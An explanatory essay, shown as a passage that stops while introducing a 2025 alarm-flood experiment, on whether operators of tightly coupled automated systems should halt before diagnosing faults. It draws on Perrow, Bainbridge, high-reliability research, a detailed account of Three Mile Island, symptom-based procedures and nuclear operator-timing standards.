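# Stopping an automated system before the cause is known: operators, cascading failures and time pressure

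## The time operators have and the time diagnosis takes

Power grids, nuclear reactors, airliners, stock exchanges and data centres run mostly under automatic control, and people supervise them in case that control is not enough. When something goes wrong, the operator can keep the system running while finding and fixing the fault, or can stop all or part of the system and look for the fault afterwards. The first option takes longer, and some faults spread faster than anyone can identify them.

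Suppose a reactor in a small chemical plant is making a batch of resin. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. At ten past three in the morning, a high-temperature alarm sounds. The one worker in the control room can think of three explanations: a cooling valve has stuck, a pump is failing, or the temperature sensor has broken and the reactor is fine. Each needs a different repair. The worker can also press a button that cuts the feed and opens a separate emergency cooling line. This works whatever the cause, but it ruins the batch. If the reactor really is overheating, the worker has about twelve minutes before the reaction is running too fast for any cooling to catch up.

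The *operator* is the person currently responsible for a running system, such as a control-room worker, a pilot, a trader or an on-call engineer. *Diagnosis* means working out which fault is producing the signs the operator sees. To *halt* a system is to stop all or part of its activity. To *override* it is to replace an automatic action with the operator's own. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand has overridden it without halting anything. *Automatic protection* is equipment or software that acts when a measurement reaches a set limit, without waiting for a person, as a household fuse does.

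A *safe state* is a condition the system can stay in without the harm growing. The resin reactor is in one when it is cold and its feed is off, but an aircraft in flight with its engines off is not. A *false stop* is a halt that proves unnecessary, and *stop authority* is a recognised right to halt or override a system without first proving the cause or asking permission. A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each brings on the next. Cascades are hard on operators partly because each failed part may set off its own alarms, which can cause an *alarm flood*, meaning more alarms than an operator can read and rank in the time available.

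### A budget in minutes

The *time available* runs from the first sign an operator could see to the *point of no return*, the moment after which no action open to the operator prevents the harm. In the resin plant that is twelve minutes. The moment belongs to the reactor and not to the button: cooling that starts at minute eleven and needs four minutes to take hold comes too late. So the *time needed* has to include the system's own response, and the whole sum has to fit:

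notice + diagnose + decide + act + system response ≤ time available

With invented but plausible figures, the two courses open to the operator look like this.

| Minutes | Diagnose first | Halt first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnose | 9 | left until later |
| Decide | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Reactor responds | 4 | 4 |
| **Time needed** | **16** | **7** |
| **Time available** | **12** | **12** |

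The operator who diagnoses first finds the right fault and chooses the right repair, but is four minutes too late to save the reactor, even though nobody made a mistake. Better training would help less than one might hope, since cutting the diagnosis from nine minutes to six would still leave the operator a minute late.

Halting without first looking for the cause would leave five minutes to spare. The operator can therefore spend five minutes looking before halting, provided the search ends at minute six whether or not it has produced an answer. In many systems this is a better instruction than "always stop at once". Its weakness is that operators have no clock showing the point of no return, so they must rely on the twelve-minute figure, which someone estimated in advance for a fault they could imagine.

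### Why some systems leave so little time

The best-known account of why operators may not have enough time to diagnose a failure comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who based it on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), sorted systems by two properties.

The first is interactive complexity, which concerns how failures combine. Perrow called systems such as assembly lines linear, because a breakdown halfway along the line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so two small failures can interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated. Perrow's signs of complexity include parts packed close together, components that share a connection, feedback loops, controls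 that affect one another, and instruments that measure the process only indirectly.

Tight coupling, the second property, means that a system has little slack, so a change in one part quickly and directly affects another. Processing cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Operators have little margin in supplies, equipment or staff, and few substitutes beyond those the designers provided. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system. A university that loses a lecturer, for example, can find another or move the course to the spring. Loosely coupled systems can still be complex, as universities are. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, so when part of it fails, everyone can see what is happening but may be unable to stop it.

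Complexity makes diagnosis take longer, and tight coupling shortens the time available for it. Perrow claimed that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures interact, defeat the safeguards and spread. Such an accident is "normal" because it is built into the system, even if it is very rare. Far more accidents come from the simple failure of a component, and Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes rather than to this kind of interaction. The distinction matters less to an operator under time pressure than to a theorist, because one broken part in a tightly coupled system can use up the twelve minutes just as well as an unusual combination of four.

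The theory's measurements are a weak point. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) objected that Perrow graded whole industries, although coupling is a property of particular designs. They also argued that his grades fit the accident records badly, since he placed commercial aircraft among the dangerous systems although they have few accidents, and mining lower although it has many. Perrow had conceded that his grading might be circular, with a low accident rate implicitly taken as evidence of loose coupling.

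Their counter-example is air traffic control. Its designers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected before it matters. This is an objection to Perrow's chart but not to the two properties, and it makes them more useful. If coupling is partly a design choice, engineers can give operators more time by accepting a less efficient system. They can also reduce that time. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, pointed out that software has let engineers connect large numbers of interacting components, so that a disturbance in one part affects distant parts.

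### What automation leaves for people to do

Perrow's theory concerns the machinery, while Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who operate it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from the observation that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it cannot handle a situation. Operators therefore have to deal with the rare, hard failures after automation has taken away most of what would help them.

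An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills like this decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy correction, which makes diagnosis harder when it most needs to be quick. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

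Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Someone controlling a process by hand keeps track of what has just changed, what is about to happen and what to do next. This knowledge takes time to build up, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who must take over suddenly has only minimal information to act on. In the resin plant, the total time available is shorter than even a fifteen-minute preparation period.

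Automation can also delay the moment when operators notice a fault. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which almost nothing happens, so they need alarms to alert them. But Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse more than they help. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which is why Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Suppose that the resin plant's pump weakens slowly and the controller opens the cooling valve a little wider each minute. The temperature stays flat until the valve can open no further, and by then the operators have lost much of the time they had to act.

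The right response depends on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge thought the system should shut itself down. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds requires reliable automatic protection, and if nobody can provide it and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Between those speeds, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them. If the response takes more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should do some of them.

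The paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments. Its "several minutes" and "a few seconds" are rough ranges that Bainbridge did not measure, but the reasoning holds without exact boundaries. Bainbridge also thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a good reason to postpone diagnosis until that pressure is gone.

### When a stop is worth its cost

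Fitting a halt into the time available does not make it a good idea. Halts cost money, and operators who stop the plant at every flicker will soon have no plant. A simple rule gives the shape of the trade-off. It is an illustration, and no industry standard. Let *p* be the chance that the runaway is real, *L* the loss that a halt would avoid, and *C* the cost of a false stop. Then halt when

*p* × *L* > *C*

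Suppose a ruined batch of resin costs $200,000 and an exploded reactor costs $20 million. The expected cost of continuing equals the cost of stopping when *p* is 1%. If one such alarm in twenty is real, continuing has an expected cost of $1 million, five times the cost of stopping, so the operator should press the button. An operator who follows this rule will stop for a false alarm nineteen times in twenty, but twenty stops cost $4 million in total and prevent one $20 million explosion. A manager who judges the operator by the number of false stops would therefore be penalizing good decisions.

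Waiting for evidence changes both sides of the inequality. Suppose a few minutes of checking would show for certain whether the heat is real. In nineteen cases out of twenty, the check shows that it isn't and saves the batch. In the twentieth, *p* rises to 100%, but the halt comes late. A late halt may fail, so the loss it can be expected to avoid is smaller. Even when it works, it costs more, say $400,000 instead of $200,000, because half-cured resin has begun to set inside the vessel.

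If a late halt works nine times in ten, the expected cost of waiting is 5% of ($400,000 + 10% of $20 million), or $120,000. Stopping at once costs a certain $200,000, so the operator should check first. If a late halt works only half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises to $520,000, and the operator should stop now. The two options cost the same when a late halt works about 82% of the time.

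That probability stays close to 100% as long as the remaining steps fit in the time available, then drops steeply. The cost rule and the time budget therefore lead to much the same conclusion, that a quick check adds little risk while there is time to spare and a great deal after that. Knowing roughly when the drop begins is more useful to the operator than knowing *p* precisely. In the example, *p* could be wrong by a factor of almost five before an immediate halt stopped being worthwhile.

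This calculation can go wrong in two ways. Where there is no safe state, *C* includes the new danger that stopping creates, which may be as large as *L*. The operator's *C* may also differ from the company's. An operator who expects a reprimand for every false stop, and expects to share the blame for an explosion with the pump's manufacturer, is working with different numbers from those in the safety manual.

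### Who may press the button

Perrow thought that the two properties of dangerous systems, tight coupling and complexity, made contradictory demands on who should have authority. In a tightly coupled system, processes are fast and invariable, and only the top levels of the organisation see the state of the whole. Decisions therefore have to be central, which in practice means that someone makes them beforehand and drills people to carry them out. In a complex system, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to act on what they see. The resin company's chief engineer, who knows how little margin the reactor has, would like a rule to press the button at once, but the operator on shift may know that a contractor was working on the sensor cable that afternoon.

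Perrow wrote that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for one system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. In Perrow's view, risky systems were usually too centralised because designers and managers prefer centralisation, though immediate, central responses did have advantages. Perrow saw "no clear solution" short of a massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

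Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organisations had solved the problem anyway. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electric utility and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work at speed with very few disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who later tested the idea, gave a fair description of its central belief, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes. He wrote that good design and management can compensate for well-known human frailties and make an organisation much more rational than the individuals in it.

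Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that aircraft carriers had a steep, by-the-book military hierarchy on paper, but that during flight operations the crew behaved as if it were nearly flat, because events on the deck happen too quickly for appeals up a chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and under the proper circumstances the obligation, to suspend flight operations immediately without clearing it with superiors. Officers might review and criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not penalise the sailor for being wrong, and often publicly congratulated one who was right.

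This is complete stop authority, and it corrects the mismatch in the cost rule because the navy has removed most of the personal consequences of a false stop. It also answers Perrow's claim of impossibility, since the organisation changes its structure according to what it is doing. The formal hierarchy remains in place to handle discipline, promotion and the occasional deadlock, while people on the front line make the decisions that must be made within seconds.

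Rochlin and colleagues did not credit the result to that one rule. Crews trained constantly, and many people listened in on one another's work. As many as a dozen might monitor the settings of the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft, and react to anything that departed from the expected routine. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million separate settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. (Across the whole fleet, experienced crew put the number of serious setting errors at perhaps six or seven in twenty years.)

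The organisational theorist Karl Weick concluded from cases like these that organisations have to match the complexity of their technology with human complexity, partly by delegating responsibility, according to PSNet's 2019 abstract of his article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*. Weick and others later argued that in a crisis, decisions move to the front-line workers with the judgement to make them.

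Sagan replied in a 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, which examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system to see which theory explained them better. According to Perrow, high-reliability theory explained them less well. The organisations that ran the weapons had their own interests to protect, training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong thing. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices can do more harm than good. Perrow was hardly neutral, however, and Leveson and colleagues thought the near misses could support either side. They could be evidence of luck or of strong defences, and the absence of an accidental detonation does not settle which.

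There are good reasons to be cautious about copying the carriers. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its studies cannot establish that the practices it observed caused those records. The group visited ships in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. Roberts later noted in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original studies covered subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation.

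Leveson and colleagues also made a narrower point, which weakens Perrow's dilemma more than the rest. The junior sailor may call off a landing but may not order one. Calling it off puts the aircraft back in the air over a mostly empty sea, which is a safe state with respect to that hazard, and the sailor can make this decision without knowing what the rest of the ship is doing. Perrow argued for central control because he thought decisions needed a view of the whole system. A decision to stop doesn't need that view if the safe state exists and nothing else is in the way. Other local decisions, such as improvising a repair or departing from a procedure, usually do need it, and Leveson and colleagues were much less impressed by front-line judgement in those cases. Operators have prevented some accidents and caused others by breaking rules, and the information needed to tell these cases apart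 usually becomes available only afterwards.

A pilot who dislikes the look of a landing at a busy airport can go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away, and is obviously right to do so if there is a clear danger on the runway. But Leveson and colleagues described recent near misses in which an aircraft going around came too close to another taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor any individual controller had the information to avoid this. Leveson and colleagues still wanted pilots to have the right to go around, and looked for remedies in changing takeoff and landing procedures, building new runways and redistributing traffic.

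## Three Mile Island, 1979: procedures that do not require a diagnosis

Perrow built his theory on a slow accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators had well over an hour in which either of two simple actions would probably have saved the reactor: closing a backup valve or leaving the emergency cooling running. They were also free to override the plant's automatic protection, and within five minutes they had turned the emergency cooling down. They thought the reactor held too much water, but it was losing water through a valve that had stuck open.

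### From the first pump to the block valve

A reactor of this kind heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. Pumps move the water around a closed circuit between the reactor core and the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Operators regulate the pressure with the *pressurizer*, a tank on the reactor circuit with water at the bottom and steam at the top. They also use its water level to judge how much water the whole circuit holds. A *relief valve* on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can close a *block valve* on the same line. If the pressure drops too low, *high-pressure injection* automatically pumps emergency water into the circuit.

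At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. The reactor was still not in a safe state, because radioactive material in the fuel kept giving off heat, at first about 6% as much as before, and the core needed water to carry that heat away.

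Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. A separate fault distracted them. Two valves that should have been open were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed this. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, opened those valves after eight minutes.

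About two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and injection started automatically at about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one of the two injection pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute after that, water in the reactor circuit began to boil. The crew then also started draining water from the circuit.

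In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the circuit's water escaped. Shortly after five o'clock, the large circulating pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew followed their training and turned the pumps off to protect them, two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. This ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about six, some of the fuel rods had burst.

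The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. It is still unclear who thought of closing it. An engineer from the company that supplied the reactor had asked about the valve in a telephone call, and Frederick once testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it. But he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If so, they ended the leak without having diagnosed it. Almost another hour passed before the operators restored full injection, and then they left it on for only 18 minutes.

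President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commissioners agreed in their *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. Instead, the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, by the commission's estimate. Nearly all the radioactive iodine that left the fuel stayed inside the plant, but the commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the reactor.

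### Why the wrong diagnosis looked right

Frederick later said the operators cut the injection because the gauge showed the water level in the pressurizer rising fast, which suggested that "we were soon going to have a solid system". A system is solid when water fills all of it, including the space in the pressurizer where steam should be. Pressure is then hard to control, and the equipment may be damaged. Instructors had taught the operators to avoid this condition.

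The gauge was working, and the water level in the pressurizer really was rising. The level falls in most small leaks, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As water in the reactor turned to steam, it pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the circuit emptied. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, noted that nobody had trained the operators to expect a rising level during a leak. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and was also puzzled, because he had never seen a very high level together with low pressure.

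Other signs did point to a leak, and the crew found an explanation for most of them.

| What the crew saw | What they made of it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A light showing a signal to close the relief valve | The valve had closed | The valve was stuck open |
| A high and rising pressurizer level | The circuit was nearly full | Steam was pushing water up into the tank |
| About 230°F in the relief valve's drain pipe | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening | Hot water and steam were still escaping |
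| An alarm at 4:11 for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Water of unknown origin, which they should not pump outside | The drain tank was overflowing |
| Circulating pumps shaking at 5:00 | The pumps or pipes might break | The pumps were moving steam |

The pipe temperature was the best clue. One of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required the operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe normally ran at nearly 200°F because one of the valves above it leaked slightly. The operators had therefore learned to disregard a reading that should have made them act. The 130°F instruction was a good one because it called for an easy action without requiring anyone to find out why the pipe was hot, but the unrepaired leak made it useless.

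The crew also had to pick these signs out of more than 100 alarms that went off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust testified, adding that it gave the crew no useful information.

### What the Kemeny Commission made of operator error

The Kemeny Commission accepted that inappropriate operator action was the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but thought this explained little. Other investigators had named operator error as the fundamental cause. Training had prepared the operators for normal operation but hardly at all for serious accidents. The written procedures were so confusing that a reader could think they recommended what the crew did.

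A similar failure had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the injection. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues in a memorandum that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

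Davis-Besse is strong evidence against blaming the accident on one bad crew, because two crews at different plants saw the same misleading combination of readings and made the same mistake. The commissioners went further and called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable". Such a judgment is easy to make afterwards, but the ignored warnings support it.

The control room made matters worse. According to the Kemeny Commission, operators had no way to suppress unimportant alarms. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing combined the two to show that the water was boiling. The plant's architect-engineers, Burns and Roe, had recognised the danger of too many alarms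 while designing the room but never resolved it. An operator complained to superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the company changed nothing.

The commissioners traced these problems to what one witness, the NRC's Roger Mattson, repeatedly called a "mindset". Engineers and regulators had concentrated on the worst failure they could imagine, the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. Because such a break would leave operators no time to help, designers had automated the response. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to act, but designers had given much less thought to what operators would see or do during one. They assumed that operators could only improve the situation.

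### When the override does the damage

A sailor on a carrier's deck who calls off a landing sends the aircraft to a safer place. Frederick also acted quickly without waiting for a full diagnosis, but he stopped the system that was keeping the core cool, and the reactor was wrecked. The control rods had already halted the nuclear reaction by then. Good arguments for giving operators the authority to stop a dangerous process do not carry over to the authority to stop the protection against it.

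Leaving the emergency water injection on unnecessarily would have filled the cooling circuit, made pressure hard to control and perhaps damaged some equipment, whereas cutting it when it was needed risked damaging the core. An operator would therefore have to be very sure that the circuit was full before turning off the water, and a single gauge was poor grounds for such confidence.

Operators sometimes need to override automatic protection. Emergency injection can start when nothing is wrong, and someone eventually has to turn it off. *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study by Bott and Haas, found enough such cases to analyse statistically how long operators took to reset the system. An operator who has mostly seen false starts may well suspect another. Manual action also helped at Three Mile Island, where Faust restored water to the steam generators and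 the crew eventually closed the block valve. Operators needed a way to tell, without first knowing what had gone wrong, when it was safe to turn protection down.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly *event-based*. Each covered one kind of accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes how this approach assumes operators will behave. After the first shock, they identify the accident as one of a set of known scenarios, find the matching procedure and carry it out. Operators who choose the wrong scenario may carry out the wrong procedure without error, and if two faults happen together, there may be no procedure that fits.

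*Symptom-based* procedures start from instrument readings and direct operators to protect a few critical functions, such as keeping the core covered with water, regardless of what has disturbed them. The type that owners of Westinghouse reactors adopted in the 1980s runs roughly as follows.

1. **Check the automatic actions.** The crew confirm that the control rods have dropped, the turbine has stopped, the emergency pumps are running and water is reaching the steam generators. If something has not happened, they do it by hand. At Three Mile Island this check would probably have exposed the closed feedwater valves well before the eighth minute.
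2. **Check the relief valve.** If it is open when the pressure is too low to justify it, the crew close it, and if it will not close they shut the block valve. The misleading light of 1979 could have defeated this step, so the crew's safety cannot depend on it alone.
3. **Leave injection on until several conditions hold together.** The water must be safely below its boiling point at the current pressure. The steam generators must be able to carry heat away, the pressure must be steady or rising, and the pressurizer must contain enough water.
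4. **Keep checking the critical functions in a fixed order.** One member of the crew works through short decision trees of yes-or-no questions about the readings. They cover whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is cool, whether heat has somewhere to go, whether the reactor vessel and the surrounding building are within their limits, and how much water the circuit holds. Each tree ends in a colour. Red means that the crew drop what they are doing and restore that function.
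5. **Look for the cause.** The crew now use further readings to choose a recovery procedure for a particular fault. They go on checking the functions meanwhile, so that a wrong choice shows up as a function getting worse.

The third step would have mattered most. When Frederick cut the injection, the pressurizer level was high enough, but the pressure was falling, the steam generators had boiled dry and the water was about a minute from boiling. An operator applying the rule would not have cut the injection, even if they still believed the relief valve was shut.

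This is close to the advice to halt first and diagnose later, except that the prepared response here is to keep something running. Beare and colleagues noted that operators often respond to symptoms before they have fully worked out what happened, then use the plant's reaction as a clue. A symptom-based procedure makes use of this way of diagnosing, which departs from the sequence an event-based procedure requires.

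One reasonable objection is that some accidents need a specific response, and general protection can make them worse. If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, reactor water leaks into the steam system and can escape the building. Continued injection feeds the leak, so the crew must work out which generator has failed and isolate it. The procedures do include a diagnosis, in the fifth step, and the crew make it while the core has water. This section's title is therefore slightly exaggerated, since the procedures only avoid requiring a diagnosis at the start or requiring the first one to be right.

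The functions can also conflict. Pumping in cold water protects the core, but cold water at high pressure strains the steel of an old reactor vessel. Engineers settle such conflicts in advance, when they have time to calculate, by fixing the order of the functions. That order cannot be the best for every accident, but it is probably better than one operators improvise while an accident is happening.

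A harder problem is that the crew relies on instruments to detect symptoms. If a gauge is off its scale or an indicator light is wrong, the crew can answer every question according to the instruments and still take the wrong action. Using several independent readings, as the injection rule does, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The procedures therefore depend on instruments that keep working in accident conditions, and several at Three Mile Island did not.

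Operators may come to follow symptom-based procedures without understanding the plant. The Kemeny Commission wanted operators who thoroughly understood how the plant worked and could respond to unusual combinations of small failures. It also warned against equating compliance with safety. The procedures do not replace an understanding of the plant, but they give operators who have it more time to use it.

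### How many minutes a design must allow

Even with good procedures, a designer must decide how soon to count on a person to act. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that when a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help for about 30 minutes.

Under the British scheme, the 30 minutes start when the operator receives an indication that the plant needs protection. The Western European regulators' association counts its 30 minutes from the fault itself, so any delay in detecting the fault leaves operators less time. British designers also estimate how long operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The safety analysis may not count on any operator action until that estimated time or 30 minutes has passed, whichever is later. The operators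 must then finish acting early enough for the equipment to bring the plant to a safe state.

According to ONR, the 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. It does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ from one event to another. ONR allows exceptions in simpler situations. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm can be expected to stop the crane in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls and the right action is always to stop.

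The guide also covers the kind of override Frederick made. Operators may start a safety system early, and may step in if one fails to work. But during the 30 minutes, it should not be possible for them to turn down a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. Pressure at Three Mile Island stayed low, so under such a rule the injection would presumably have kept running through the most confusing part of the accident. It is less certain what the crew would have done once the 30 minutes were over. For more than four hours they failed to recognise the danger of uncovering the core, and a waiting period gives people time to think but does not ensure that they reach the right diagnosis.

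American regulators considered requiring a time rule but eventually decided against it. In 1978, the year before the accident, the NRC opened generic issue B-17, on whether operators or machines should carry out certain safety actions. *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* gives the NRC staff's 1982 estimate of the benefits and costs of new rules. The staff assumed that a trained operator under heavy stress would fail about once in 100 attempts, and an automatic control about once in 10,000. They also assumed that operators carried out only 10% of the actions needed soon after an accident began, and that new rules would automate half of those. On those assumptions, changes to short-term and later actions together would reduce total risk by less than 3%, at a cost of $72 million across 143 plants. The staff warned that the ratio of benefit to cost could be wrong by a factor of 10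 or even 100.

More automation would not by itself have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, where injection started automatically and an operator then reduced it. In 2000 the NRC closed B-17 without new requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and risk studies at each plant had dealt with the concern. They did not separate the effects of these measures, so the decision is weak evidence of how much the procedures achieved on their own.

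A voluntary American standard does set times. It grew out of an unwritten "ten-minute rule", under which designers did not rely on an operator for the first ten minutes of an accident. According to Bott and Haas, a committee of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began turning this rule into a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the first draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. A 1976 draft gave 10 minutes for the more frequent, milder events and 20 for the rarer, more serious ones. The committee admitted it had no data to justify these numbers.

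The draft that Beare and colleagues tested in 1982 had two intervals. The first was for recovering from the shock, diagnosing and planning, and lasted 5, 10 or 20 minutes depending on the severity of the event. The second was for carrying out the action, and allowed one minute to read a simple indication and decide what to do, plus 45 seconds for each switch or control the operator had to work. Designers could leave out the one minute if the action came immediately after the first interval.

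Suppose a moderately rare event sets off an alarm, the response involves four switches, and the pump takes a minute to have an effect. The draft allows 10 minutes for diagnosis and 3 for the switches. Adding the minute for the pump brings the total to 14. If the plant would reach its limit 15 minutes after the alarm, the designer could leave the action to an operator. If it would reach the limit in 12, the designer would have to automate the action or change the system.

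Beare and colleagues ran 24 teams of operators from three utilities through up to ten malfunctions each on a boiling-water reactor simulator. They estimated the time by which 95% of teams would have taken the first correct action.

| Malfunction | Draft's diagnosis interval | 95% of teams acted within |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine shutdown | 5 min | 54 s |
| Condenser tube leak | 5 min | 5 min 22 s |
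| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 min | 6 min 27 s |
| Loss of outside power | 10 min | 55 s |
| Relief valve failure | 10 min | 5 min 50 s |
| Damaged fuel | 20 min | 22 s |

Most of the response times fell within the draft's limits. The draft based those limits on severity, but the response times had no systematic relation to it. Teams responded fastest to the most serious event, because its alarms were unambiguous and the response was familiar. They were slow when the signs were vague or scattered. To confirm the relief valve failure, for example, someone had to leave the main panel and read a recorder on a back panel. The experiment included only one event in the most serious class and two in the middle one, too few to settle what the limits should be, but the results suggest that designers should consider how clear the signs are.

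The draft had a larger gap. Bott and Haas pointed out that it specified how long operators need to complete a required action correctly but did not try to deal with harmful actions. An early version, ANS's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, covered only actions that the plant's design relied on, so it did not cover Frederick turning down the injection. Designers were concerned that operators might act too slowly, but the trouble at Three Mile Island came from an operator who quickly took the wrong action.

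ANS first published the standard, ANS-58.8, as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). Designers used it to decide whether an operator could perform an action or they had to automate it or redesign the system. Operators could perform a safety action only if one error in working one control would not take the plant beyond its design requirements, according to the NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997).

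The NRC issued that notice because more plants were moving the other way, replacing automatic actions with manual ones or giving operators less time. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, a 1996 change to emergency procedures left operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new source of water after a small leak. An earlier version of this task had required more than ten manual actions. If the new version required as many, they would take at least seven and a half minutes, using the 1982 draft's figure of 45 seconds per action. NRC inspectors found too little evidence that crews could finish in time if a particular valve failed. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the company's analysis had left out plausible operator errors.

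The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), again had separate intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action. NRC staff proposed to settle B-17 by endorsing this standard, but the ACRS, the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety, objected in 1995. The committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) explains that the standard's technical basis had not been available to review. The shortage of evidence behind the ten-minute rule was still a problem after more than twenty years.

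The current edition is ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024. The title no longer includes the word "design", and the scope now includes validating, tracking and documenting how long manual actions take. These tasks continue throughout a plant's life, so they can address problems like the one at Salem, where a later change to the procedures used up the operators' time.

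### Alarm floods and digital screens in recent experiments

Two recent studies are relevant to the alarm flood and the misleading light. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87. The first group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. The second had alarms that the designers had ranked and filtered, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant that identified faults and suggested steps.

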